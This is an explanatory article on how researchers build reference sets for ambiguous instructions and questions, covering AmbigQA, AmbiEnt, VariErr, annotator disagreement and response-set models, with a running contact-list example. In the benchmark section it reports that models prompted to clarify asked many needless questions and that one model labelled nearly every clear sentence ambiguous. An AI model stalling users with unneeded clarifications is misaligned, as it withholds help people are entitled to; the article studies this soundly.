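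The competition's most accurate system scored 53.9% when its answer had to match a reference answer, 67.4% when raters had to find it definitely correct, and 79.9% when "possibly correct" was enough. Part of the first increase came from trivial differences in wording, such as "about 930 BCE" against "around 930 BCE". The order of the systems hardly changed when the organisers used only unambiguous questions, though two systems less than a point apart swapped places. A poor reference set may therefore be good enough for ranking systems, but not for measuring how often a system misreads its users.

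### AmbiEnt: finding readings by what follows from a sentence

AmbigQA's method needs a question whose answer can be looked up. Most sentences have no such answer, and a complete list of their grammatical readings can be very long. In one collection of analysed sentences, 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses, depending on how words such as "every" and "some" combine. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) cite this figure in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* to explain why they listed only the readings that affect a particular conclusion.

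AmbiEnt uses natural language inference, where the label "neutral" means that the premise leaves the hypothesis open. One premise reads "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", and the hypothesis is that the cat was not hit. If "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried", the cat may be fine and the label is neutral. If it means "I'm sorry to share", the speaker is reporting an accident and the label is contradiction. The item therefore has a set of two labels, with a rewrite for each.

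The researchers wrote 142 items themselves or took them from textbooks and earlier datasets. For the rest, they had InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, write sentence pairs similar to ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They kept pairs for which an automatic classifier assigned a probability of at least 5% to more than one label.

Two linguistics students then worked separately on each of 2,616 pairs. They chose every label that fitted and, if they chose more than one, provided a rewrite for each. Either student could discard a badly written or offensive pair. The researchers reviewed the remaining 2,020 pairs and merged the two students' work into one set of labels and rewrites. They could revise the students' answers, add a reading that both had missed, or discard the pair. They discussed doubtful cases on video calls over several weeks.

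These steps left 1,503 pairs, which together with the first 142 make 1,645 items. More than one label applies to 35.2% of them. The researchers had searched for sentences that were likely to be ambiguous, so this figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary English is ambiguous. Exactly two rewrites exist for 97.5% of the ambiguous sentences. The rewrites are on average just over two words longer than the originals, so clearing up an ambiguity usually takes little extra text.

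The merging step depended heavily on the researchers' judgment. Four of them labelled the same 50 items to check their consistency, and their kappa was 0.65 for "entailment", 0.62 for "contradiction" and 0.44 for "neutral". Agreement was lowest for "neutral", which means that the text doesn't settle the matter and requires readers to decide how much they may infer.

### Nine annotators, two readings and a distractor

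Liu and colleagues then tested whether people outside the project would recognise the readings. Nine crowdworkers experienced in this kind of task reviewed each ambiguous item in three steps.

1. They saw the original pair and chose one label.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three candidate interpretations, and marked each one that they considered possible. Two were the rewrites from the dataset, and the third was a *distractor*, a sentence close in meaning to the original.
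3. They saw the original pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence, and chose one label for each version.

Agreement was barely above chance in the first step, with a kappa of 0.12, but rose to 0.67 on the rewritten items in the third step. For example, one premise is that John and Anna are married, and the hypothesis is that they are not a couple. Five workers chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". All nine chose "contradiction" when the wording of the premise was "married to each other". When it was "both married", seven chose "neutral" and two chose "entailment".

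This is better evidence than the studies of labels alone, because changing only the meaning of the sentence removed most of the disagreement. It doesn't show how much disagreement in ordinary NLI data comes from ambiguity, since Liu and colleagues used only sentences that experts had already found ambiguous. Even with the clearer sentences, two workers invalidly inferred that people who are both married are not a couple.

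In the second step, workers accepted the true readings 96.7% of the time, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every true reading of an item. So most of the people who split evenly over John and Anna would have accepted both readings.

The workers also accepted the distractors 46.7% of the time, but this figure overstates how often they approved wrong readings, because many distractors were not really wrong. The researchers made the distractors by machine-translating each sentence into Yoruba, a West African language, and back into English. They chose a language for which translation programs have little training data, so that the result would be close to the original but often slightly off.

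The rewritten sentences varied a great deal in how far they strayed from the original meaning. In one original, it is currently March and a couple plan to hold their wedding "next December". Eight of nine workers accepted the rewrite, "It is March, and they are to be married in December", and they were right to, because it is a fair paraphrase. Only one worker accepted a rewrite that changed more interesting seminars next quarter to "exciting conventions in the next half". The 46.7% acceptance rate is an average over good and bad paraphrases, so the rate for readings that are actually wrong is probably lower, but the experiment didn't measure it.

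The wedding example also shows that people can accept a paraphrase that isn't a separate reading. The original could mean this coming December or December of the following year, and the paraphrase fits both. If a developer added such a paraphrase to a reference set, an assistant could pass by matching it without choosing either reading. Asking "Could the text mean this?" can't detect these paraphrases, but the third step can, because people should disagree again when they have to draw a conclusion from a paraphrase that keeps the ambiguity.

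Taken at face value, the two percentages also show how much weight one worker's answer deserves. Workers accepted true readings about twice as often as distractors (96.7% against 46.7%), but rejected distractors about sixteen times as often as true readings (53.3% against 3.3%). One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a reading belongs on the list, while one rejection is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't. These ratios would change with other distractors, and nine people's answers about the same sentence are not independent evidence.

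In the contact-list survey, nine of twenty people (45%) accepted reading C, which merges Ana Ruiz's two rows. That is close to the rate for AmbiEnt's distractors, so it is not enough evidence on its own that C is a real reading of the instruction. Developers can make such rates easier to interpret by including candidates that are fluent but plainly wrong. Reading D, which deletes almost everyone, is a better candidate of this kind than a near-paraphrase would be, and only one person accepted it.

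### What counts as one reading

The two datasets would give different lists for the same text, because they draw the line between readings in different places.

| | AmbigQA | AmbiEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Questions that people typed into Google | Pairs of sentences, mostly machine-written |
| When two readings are separate | They have different answers | They lead to different labels |
| Who proposes readings | Two crowdworkers (one for training data) | Two linguistics students |
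| Who decides | A third crowdworker | The researchers |
| Readings it misses | Those with the same answer, and those whose answer isn't on Wikipedia | Those that don't change the label |

The number of readings AmbigQA lists for a question depends partly on the facts. The Harry Potter question, for example, has a third reading that AmbigQA doesn't list. "Come out in cinemas" could refer to British or American cinemas, but the date was the same in both countries, so one entry covers both. If the American release had been a week later, the same question would have had three entries.

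In AmbiEnt, whether an item counts as ambiguous depends on the hypothesis. The sentence about John and Anna has two labels when the hypothesis is that they are not a couple. If the hypothesis were "John is single", both readings would contradict it, and the item would count as unambiguous. Liu and colleagues left out such cases to concentrate on ambiguity that matters in context. They also discarded items that turned on vagueness, such as whether a man who is six feet tall is "tall". An item can have at most three labels, so five readings of a sentence could not each have a different one.

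These omissions do little harm when a developer cares about a single result, but they matter more when the developer wants to know how an assistant will read the same instruction next time. Suppose the newest rows in a contact file are also the lowest. A list based on results would have one entry for both A and B, even though the two readings will give different results as soon as somebody updates an older row.

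AmbiEnt's method suggests a way around this. A developer can write statements about the result and ask which are true under each reading, instead of comparing finished files. The readings should give different results on the test file, as they do on the original three-row list.

| Statement about the finished file | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz's phone number is 555-0101 | True | False | True | False |
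| Ana Ruiz's city is Porto | False | True | True | False |

The first statement alone can't separate A from C, and the second can't separate B from C. Together they give each of the four readings its own pattern. Annotators can judge such statements without describing a reading in their own words, and the developer can check the assistant's file against them. But somebody must first think of statements that bring out the differences. Two statements about Ana Ruiz wouldn't show whether "A. Ruiz" counts as a duplicate of her.

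A rewrite, by contrast, can express a reading that nobody expected, but its author may not have identified what made the text unclear. Liu and colleagues give the sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", with the hypothesis that he follows his dreams. The sentence can mean that his mother advised him to follow them, or that he ignores her advice in order to do so. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" in one version and "does not" in the other. Each version has a definite label, but neither shows which words were ambiguous. A good rewrite changes the unclear phrase so that the conclusion follows from it.

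Neither dataset records how popular a reading is. In AmbigQA, a reading that only one of two annotators found counts the same as one that both found, as long as the third annotator accepts it. In AmbiEnt, the researchers could add a reading that neither student had proposed. Both methods produce a list of readings that a careful person has approved. A developer who also wants to know how many users would accept each reading needs to run a survey.

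### Can several valid answers belong to one reading?

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, August 2026) argues that AmbigQA treats too many questions as ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answers Tbilisi and Atlanta, which conflict because no single Georgia has both capitals. "Where is the Colosseum?" has the answers Rome, Italy and Europe, which are all true at once. Both questions have several answers, but only the first has more than one meaning. A system that treats the second as ambiguous will annoy people by asking whether they want the city or the country.

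They therefore call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that can't all be true under one interpretation. To apply this definition, they asked whether two answers could go into a single reply without making either one incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. If so, they treated them as one reading. This covers three kinds of case:

- Answers that are parts of a list, such as the places where a film crew worked.
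- Answers that identify the same thing more or less exactly, such as the mountain peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine stands.
- Answers that describe sides of the same thing, such as the band and the vocalist who perform a song.

Lee and colleagues applied these rules to 2,000 AmbigQA questions and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, they relabeled 206 as unambiguous and 15 as ambiguous. This left 414 ambiguous questions, which implies that about 605 had that label before and roughly a third of those lost it. If the same proportion held for all of AmbigQA's development data, the share of ambiguous questions would fall from about half to about a third. This estimate is rough because the sample excluded questions about changing facts, which are often ambiguous.

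Some of AmbigQA's published examples would not count as ambiguous under the new rules. For the question of where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, the dataset has separate entries for the beach scenes, the castle and the main filming, which are parts of a list. For a question about who sings a hymn, it has one entry for the group and one for the lead singer. The Harry Potter question would probably still count as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues still count a question about when *The Simpsons* first aired, because the 1987 short and the 1989 series have different dates.

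The argument holds for "Rome" and "Italy", which a reference set clearly shouldn't list as two readings. But the definition refers to "a single interpretation", and annotators have to decide what counts as one. People can disagree about whether the singer and the band are parts of one answer or answers to two questions. Someone filling in a quiz form that asks for a person's name would not accept the band. Lee and colleagues made all the labels themselves. Two of them agreed on 88% of a shared sample of 150 questions (kappa 0.81), but that sample included fragments such as "what is the", which are easy to classify.

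Their test needs some adjustment for instructions. An assistant can mention both Rome and Italy in one reply, but it can't leave two different contact files in the same place, so the test would count any difference between files as a conflict, even a trivial one. Suppose two assistants both follow reading A, but one leaves the rows in their old order and the other sorts them by name. The files differ, although both assistants understood "keep the latest" the same way. Each entry in a reference set should therefore describe a reading and allow every output that fits it.

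Lee and colleagues also left out questions whose readings all lead to the same answer, because a system can answer these without asking what the user meant. That makes sense for a single reply, but it has the same drawback as AmbigQA's rule when an instruction will be reused on new files.

### What language models have scored

Early results on both datasets were poor. On AmbigQA in 2020, the best system in Min and colleagues' study had an F1 of 35.9 for its answers on the test data, and 26.0 on questions with several answers. On AmbiEnt in 2023, crowdworkers judged GPT-4's rewrites and labels correct for 32% of items, against about 90% for the dataset's own. For 76% of pairs of readings, GPT-4 contradicted itself, answering that a sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

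Later results depend heavily on what researchers ask the model to do. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 62 pairs of ambiguous and clear AmbiEnt items. The models called between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous items ambiguous, and mostly just gave a label. On a different dataset, about whom "he" or "she" refers to, GPT-4o recognized over 99% of ambiguous sentences with one prompt, but answered only 5% of the clear ones correctly because it called nearly everything ambiguous. AmbiEnt is still used to test whether a method can detect unclear input, for example in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), although the dataset doesn't mark which words make the input unclear.

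The most recent AmbigQA results come from simulated conversations in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 1,142 ambiguous questions with 3,649 rewrites and treats each rewrite as what a simulated user wanted to know. The model received only the original question and could answer or ask for clarification. If it assumed the wrong reading, the simulated user corrected it. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually gave the right answer in 65.1% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 63.5%, though both models have since had successors.

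Only 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. A model that always answered at once with one valid reading would score about the same, because it would match one rewrite per question, or 1,142 out of 3,649 (31.3%). The low scores therefore show that the models seldom ask before answering, not that they choose unreasonable readings. Some of their "wrong assumptions" may even be cases like the Colosseum, where the model gave one correct answer and the simulated user wanted another.

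*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) likewise finds that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. Telling them to ask only partly solves the problem. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it asked so many unnecessary questions that the share of trouble-free conversations dropped to 24.6%.

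Listing every reading is also still difficult. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) tested GPT-5.4 on a related dataset of ambiguous database questions with two or three readings each. Even at its highest reasoning setting, the model covered all the readings for only 16% of the questions, while a far smaller model they had trained for the task did so for 74%. On AmbigQA, the same training raised the small model's F1 only to 13.6 on ambiguous questions, because it had to answer from memory and often didn't know the facts. About 7% of AmbigQA's questions also have more than five readings, and one has 41.

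A low AmbigQA score can thus mean that a system missed a reading or that it found the reading but got the date wrong. Developers who test instructions can distinguish these failures by asking the assistant to state its reading before it acts, then checking the statement and the finished file separately.

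## Telling a different reading from a mistake

A developer who adds every annotator's answer to a reference set also adds the annotators' mistakes. If reading D stayed in the set for the contact list, an assistant could delete every contact but one and still pass. But dropping all the rare answers would also remove some sensible readings that few people think of first. To decide which rare answers to keep, the developer has to find out why annotators gave them.

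### Why one annotator's label differs from the rest

An annotator who disagrees with others may have understood the text differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" can grammatically describe either the bird or the cage.

The annotator may also have understood the guidelines differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where one person may mark "Berlin" as a location and another as an organisation. Both probably know that the sentence is about a government, but they differ because nobody told them how to label a city's name when it stands for one.

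Annotators can also disagree because their background knowledge differs. Chew and colleagues imagine two people checking the claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of broken bones. The one with medical training marks it true, the other marks it false, and each would give the same answer again next week. Finally, annotators get tired, skip a word or click the wrong box.

A different understanding of the text is a reason to add a reading to the reference set, but a gap in the guidelines or a lapse of attention is not. A difference in knowledge can justify a new reading or reflect a mistake. For example, the Dutch rater who takes "Cheesehead" as a slur knows a real meaning that the American doesn't, while the person who is wrong about vitamin D has a false belief.

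Confusing these causes can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites research on managers who treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. When that many people disagree, the instructions are probably unclear or the items lack necessary information, and replacing the annotators won't help.

Mistakes seem to cause a minority of disagreements, though not a negligible one. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which concerns unstated links between passages of text, attributes 31% of the disagreements examined to ambiguity and 11% to annotation error. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They gave error as the main reason in 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the question, and often decided that both answers were right.

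### What the number of votes leaves out

In the contact-list survey, C and D were each the first choice of one person, although D was a slip and C may not have been. They differ in how many people would accept them, but that count measures what other people think of a reading, not why somebody chose it. A good reading that only one careful person had noticed might also get a count of one.

Patterns across many items can expose careless annotators. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes people labelling political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout, because political criticism in Setswana is often indirect. In later batches they began to confuse every pair of labels, which suggested that they were labelling without much thought. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a statistical model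 that also separates careless annotators from groups who consistently label differently.

Methods of this kind need many labels from each person, and they are better for judging an annotator than for judging any one answer. The annotator who chose D may be careful nearly all the time and still have made a mistake here. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, found no established way to separate ambiguity in a text from unclear guidelines or annotators' behaviour. The obvious remaining option is to ask the annotators.

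### Asking for reasons along with labels

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes LiveNLI, a dataset in which 48 native English speakers labeled 122 premise–hypothesis pairs and explained every label they chose, giving 1,415 explanations. The title calls these explanations "ecologically valid" because the person who chose each label also explained it, whereas earlier projects had often shown people a "correct" label and asked them to justify it.

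The explanations showed that six answers, on three items, came from annotators who had misread the sentences. All six labels differed from the other labels for those items, so without the explanations they would have looked like human label variation. The usual precaution is to discard annotators who fail on easy control items. It did not work here because, even on twelve items where all five earlier annotators had agreed, some new annotators chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons.

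Explanations can also show that people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one example, the premise is about being sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". Two people labeled the pair "contradiction". One assumed that both sentences were about the same season, and the other reasoned that somebody who hates winter because everything looks dead probably loves summer. The researchers found 16 cases like this.

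### VariErr: judging the explanations a month later

Annotators' written explanations can still be bad, so *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second round in which annotators judged them. Its dataset, VariErr, covers 500 items picked at random from ChaosNLI, so earlier annotators had already disagreed about all of them. Three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers labelled the items.

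In the first round, each of the four annotators gave an item one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations, not counting 331 answers of "I don't know". At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names. They made 7,732 judgments of whether an explanation made sense for its label.

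An explanation is *self-validated* if the annotator who wrote it answers "yes" in the second round, and *peer-validated* if at least two of the other three annotators do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the explanations for it is self-validated. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Fleiss's kappa.

| | Explanations | Different labels per item | Agreement |
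|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated | 1,601 (82.8%) | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators themselves judged about one in seven of the labels to be errors. But many items still had more than one label after either kind of check, so mistakes explain only part of the disagreement. The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the deleted answers were mistakes, because peer-validation deletes answers that most of the other annotators reject, and this raises agreement whether or not those answers were wrong.

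Rarity is also a poor guide to which labels in the VariErr data are mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them. Among the hundred rarest, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred, but most still had at least one annotator who stood by them. Ranking the labels by how few "yes" judgments they got from other annotators worked better, with 47 errors in the first hundred.

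One item closely resembles the contact list. A man stepped through a doorway and "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down".

| Label | Chosen by | Explanation, in short | Author's later verdict | Peers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1, 2 and 3 | The picture hit Tommy's head | All three uphold theirs | 2 of 3 for each |
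| Neutral | 3 | It may have hit someone else | Upheld | 2 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 4 | Tommy isn't hurt but has a strong bad emotion | Rejected | 1 of 3 |

"Neutral" and "contradiction" have one vote each. The explanation for "neutral" identifies a real ambiguity in "his", and the annotator who wrote it and two peers uphold it. The annotator who explained "contradiction" withdraws that explanation.

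This doesn't quite prove that "contradiction" is indefensible. If the picture landed on another man's head, someone could argue that Tommy didn't hurt his own. The annotators judged a label together with a particular explanation, so they could reject a reasonable label because its explanation was clumsy.

Suppose the developer had asked the people who chose C and D the same two questions. The person who chose C writes that "latest" can apply to each detail, so the newest phone number and the newest city should both survive. The person who chose D writes "keep only the newest contact". A month later, the first person stands by their explanation, so self-validation keeps C. The second sees that their own would delete people who have no duplicates and withdraws it, so D is removed.

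Unlike the votes alone, the written reason also shows that C's supporter was reading the words and not just hoping to keep Ana Ruiz's city.

### A model of where a label comes from

Chew and colleagues express the difference between C and D in a formula adapted from survey research. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one survey and four in the next, so survey researchers treat each answer as a true value plus an error. For labels, the true value may differ from one annotator to another:

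*Y*ᵢⱼₜ ~ *f*(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, and *f* is the process that turns the other quantities into a label.

- μⱼ is the meaning of the item that annotators share.
- δᵢⱼ is this annotator's stable departure from the shared meaning.
- βⱼ is how difficult or unclear the item is for everybody.
- ρᵢ is the annotator's general tendency, such as being strict.
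- σᵢⱼₜ is momentary error, for example from tiredness.

In these terms, C comes from a large δ and D from a large σ. A single answer shows only their combined effect, but asking the same person again can separate them, because σ is the only one of these quantities that changes from one occasion to the next. If an annotator slips on one item in 20, and the slips are independent, they will slip both times on only one item in 400.

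Asking an annotator the same question again can't catch a lasting mistake. An annotator who has always misunderstood a word will give the same answer every time, and the model will count the misunderstanding as part of δ. The developer still needs the annotator's written reason to notice the misunderstanding.

Few researchers ask annotators to judge the same item twice, and there is no agreed rule on how long to wait before asking again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported checking annotators' consistency over time. A recent exception is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for which annotators rated some pairs of AI responses again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale.

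Chew and colleagues applied their model to VariErr. When they treated the consensus label as correct, the rate of departures from it varied more across items than across annotators. When they treated each annotator's own later verdict as correct, the rate varied widely across annotators and hardly at all across items. Their estimates imply that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of his or her own explanations, with rates of about 2% and 21% for annotators one standard deviation below and above. Some annotators may make more mistakes, or they may be more willing to admit them.

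Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators describe VariErr better than a single shared truth does. The evidence for this is fairly thin, as they largely acknowledge. Only four people annotated the items, and none of them labelled an item a second time from scratch. Chew and colleagues instead estimate momentary error by scoring one label in two ways, which is a weak substitute for a second label. They also report that the odds of an annotator departing from consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items. But they call an item ambiguous when annotators judged more than one label valid, so part of that result follows from the definition.

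### Do people defend their slips?

Self-validation depends on people admitting mistakes, and there is good reason to doubt that they will. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed them the reply they had not chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many justified a choice they had never made, including one person who praised the accuracy of a reply that called Lucifer a planet.

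VariErr's annotators had less reason to defend their earlier choices than the people in the experiment. The experiment told people that the swapped reply was their own choice, whereas VariErr's annotators saw their explanations after a month or more, unsigned and mixed with other people's. They did not uphold 221 of their 1,933 explanations, though nobody knows how many mistakes they did uphold. A developer who wants honest second thoughts should copy the delay and the anonymity, and shouldn't ask "Why did you choose D?" straight after the choice.

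Wu's result also suggests that people sometimes make up their reasons after choosing a reading. This need not harm a reference set. If somebody picks C by accident and then finds a good argument that the words can mean C, the argument is as good as if it had come first, and C is still a possible reading. A made-up reason does harm only when it is bad, and other people can judge whether it is.

### Do other people's explanations change minds for the wrong reasons?

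Annotators may instead give up sound readings after seeing what everyone else wrote. One VariErr item pairs the premise "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility" with the hypothesis that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 chose "neutral" because the text doesn't say whether they will be delighted. In the second round, Annotator 1 rejected that explanation and accepted a colleague's explanation that "savor" implies delight. The other two annotators still thought Annotator 1's original explanation made sense.

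There were other cases like this. The published counts imply that annotators did not uphold 61 of their own explanations for "neutral", and that their peers upheld 35 of these, some of which were probably sound.

Persuasion can sometimes correct a mistake. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people factual questions about unfamiliar technology. The share who were right rose from 41% to 58% after they read AI-written arguments for both answers, but didn't improve when an AI argued for only one. Unlike those questions, an ambiguous instruction has no single right answer, so a change of mind about it may just replace one good reading with another.

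VariErr can't show how much influence mattered, because time had passed and the annotators had also seen new arguments. Removing the names didn't hide the majority view, since anyone could see that four explanations supported one label and one supported another. A developer can fix both problems by first showing the annotator the instruction again without explanations and asking for a fresh answer. The developer can then show one explanation per reading, so that the number of explanations doesn't reveal which reading is most popular. If the person who chose D picks A before seeing any explanations, D was very likely a slip. If the person who chose C picks it again and drops it only after reading the case for A, the developer should keep C under consideration.

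### When peers remove a sound reading

Peer-validation is the stricter check, and it rejected a reasonable label for the "savor" item. The annotator who chose "entailment" upheld it, and "savor" often does mean "enjoy", but only one of three peers agreed. Across the dataset, peers rejected 92 explanations for "neutral" that the annotators who wrote them still upheld.

Some of those explanations were surely bad, but peers are not neutral judges. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with. Chew and colleagues found that whether an explanation passed depended about as much on the judge as on the item, and hardly at all on who wrote it.

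When the panel is small, the result also depends heavily on chance. Nine of the twenty people in the contact-list survey would accept C, including the one who chose it, which leaves eight of the other nineteen. If the developer picked three of those nineteen at random and required two to agree, C would pass about 38% of the time, B would pass about 95% of the time, and A would always pass. If all nineteen judged, C would fail, because eight is less than half.

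If annotators reject their own reading, that is a good reason to treat it as a mistake, at least if they did so before seeing other people's arguments. Rejection by peers shows only that the reading is unpopular or badly explained, so the developer should record it separately and check the explanation before deleting the reading.

Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per item. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the explanations instead. Removing the errors the models found improved a classifier's training more than removing the errors people found. But the models initially produced explanations for nearly every possible label, and filtering them with a strict cut-off risked discarding correct ones. If a model can produce an explanation for any reading on request,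 its explanation is little evidence that a person would read the instruction that way.

Questioning only the annotators whose reading nobody else chose costs less than questioning everyone and keeps most of the benefit of self-validation, because a reading that several people chose survives unless all of them abandon it. For the contact list, that means going back to two of the twenty annotators.

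## Asking for one reading or for every acceptable reading

In the contact-list survey, each annotator first answered a *forced choice* question, which allows exactly one answer, and then gave a response set, which could contain several readings. A reading's *acceptance share* is the fraction of annotators whose response set contains it.

The two questions produce very different results for reading C, which merges Ana Ruiz's rows. Only one of the twenty annotators chose it first (5%), but nine would accept it, so its acceptance share is 45%. In total, the annotators made 46 judgments that a reading was acceptable, an average of 2.3 each. If the developer had asked only for a forced choice, the data would contain only 20 of those judgments.

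Even a careful annotator who accepts both A and B has to leave one out if only one may be reported, and the developer can't tell this person from somebody who thinks the other reading is wrong. Much of the data on human disagreement has the same problem. ChaosNLI's new annotators each gave one label, so the even split over whether a person under a parachute "is falling to safety" could come from two groups with opposite views, or from a hundred people who found both labels reasonable and picked one more or less at random.

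### How an opinion becomes a recorded choice

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how developers should check *AI judges* against human ratings. AI judges are language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. The paper models the steps between what annotators think and what they report, and this model applies equally well to readings of an instruction.

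Each annotator has a *stable response set*, the options that he or she would consistently endorse when working carefully. Suppose one annotator's set is A, B and C. When marking the acceptable readings, the annotator may accidentally overlook one or tick a wrong one, which is *rater error*. If the annotator overlooks C, the developer sees a response set of A and B. If asked for a single reading, the annotator then has to choose between A and B even though both are acceptable, and may choose the one that came to mind first or stood higher on the page.

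In symbols, let θ* list the proportions of annotators who hold each possible stable response set for one item. The matrix **E** contains the probability of reporting each set, given the stable one. The matrix **F** contains the probability of choosing each option, given the reported set. The shares of annotators who choose each option are then

**O** = **F**(**E**θ*)

and the acceptance shares are

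**Ω** = **Λ**(**E**θ*)

where **Λ** is a table of ones and zeros that records which options belong to which sets. Both formulas include rater error, but only the one for **O** includes **F**, the step at which people drop acceptable options.

The model assumes that **E** and **F** are the same for every annotator. That is doubtful, since Chew and colleagues found in the VariErr data that some annotators rejected far more of their own explanations than others did. But letting the matrices vary by annotator would add more unknowns, so it wouldn't make the next problem easier.

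### Why first choices don't reveal acceptance

C and D were each one person's first choice, but nine people would accept C and only one would accept D. Any formula that uses only the number of first choices must therefore give C and D the same estimate, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

The reason is easiest to see with just two readings. Let θ_A be the share of annotators who accept only A, θ_B the share who accept only B, and θ_AB the share who accept both. Let *f* be the probability that somebody who accepts both picks A. If nobody makes mistakes,

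share choosing A = θ_A + *f* · θ_AB

share accepting A = θ_A + θ_AB

The difference between the two lines is (1 − *f*) · θ_AB, the share of people who accept A but report B. Forced choices contain no information about this quantity. Ten people who accept both readings and split evenly between them produce the same data as five who accept only A and five who accept only B. Even a developer who knew *f* exactly couldn't tell how many of the ten accept both.

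Four readings allow 15 non-empty response sets. Their proportions must add up to one, which leaves 14 independent unknowns, but the first choices provide only three independent numbers. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with no rater error, the choices determine the proportions only if no annotator can have more than one option in their response set. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same choices.

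First choices still give a minimum for the share of people who accept a reading. Seven out of twenty people chose B, so at least 35% accept it, assuming people choose only readings they accept. But first choices don't give a maximum, since all twenty might accept every reading on the list. A reference set has to leave some readings out, and a developer can use forced choices as evidence for a reading but hardly ever as evidence against one.

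One way to avoid the problem is to offer an option for every combination of acceptable readings. For two readings, annotators could choose "only A", "only B" or "both", and be told to pick "both" whenever both are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this wherever it is practical, and it leaves the ambiguity in the instruction to the assistant unchanged. But four readings would need 15 options and five would need 31. A separate tick box for each reading collects the same information with less text to read.

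Response sets may also be quicker to fill in. Guerdan's code repository for the paper suggests that for simple questions a response set can be less work than a forced choice, because people don't have to decide which of two good answers is better. With many options, a response set probably takes longer, since annotators have to consider each one, but this trade-off still needs proper study.

### Four ways to summarise the answers

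The developer then has to summarize the answers in a form that can be compared with a system's output. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish four such summaries, two based on forced choices and two on response sets.

| Summary | Question asked | Result for the contact list |
|---|---|---|
| Majority option | Forced choice | A |
| Choice distribution | Forced choice | A 55%, B 35%, C 5%, D 5% |
| Thresholded acceptance, with a threshold of 0.5 | Response set | A and B |
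| Acceptance shares | Response set | A 95%, B 85%, C 45%, D 5% |

The usual gold label is the option chosen most often, which needn't have over half the votes. The choice distribution also keeps the less common answers, and researchers who object to gold labels have often recommended it. But it still comes from forced choices, so B's 35% is only the share of people who preferred B. The other 65% didn't necessarily think B was wrong.

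Thresholded acceptance puts a reading in the reference set if its acceptance share reaches a chosen threshold, τ. *Coverage* then measures whether the system's answer to an instruction lies in that set or, over many instructions, the proportion of answers that do. An assistant that followed B would fail when scored against the majority option but pass when scored by coverage, which seems right for a reading that seventeen out of twenty people accept.

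Coverage is an estimate of the "true performance" that Guerdan and colleagues defined in 2024. It is only an estimate because the thresholded set contains the answers that enough annotators ticked, and these may differ from the valid answers.

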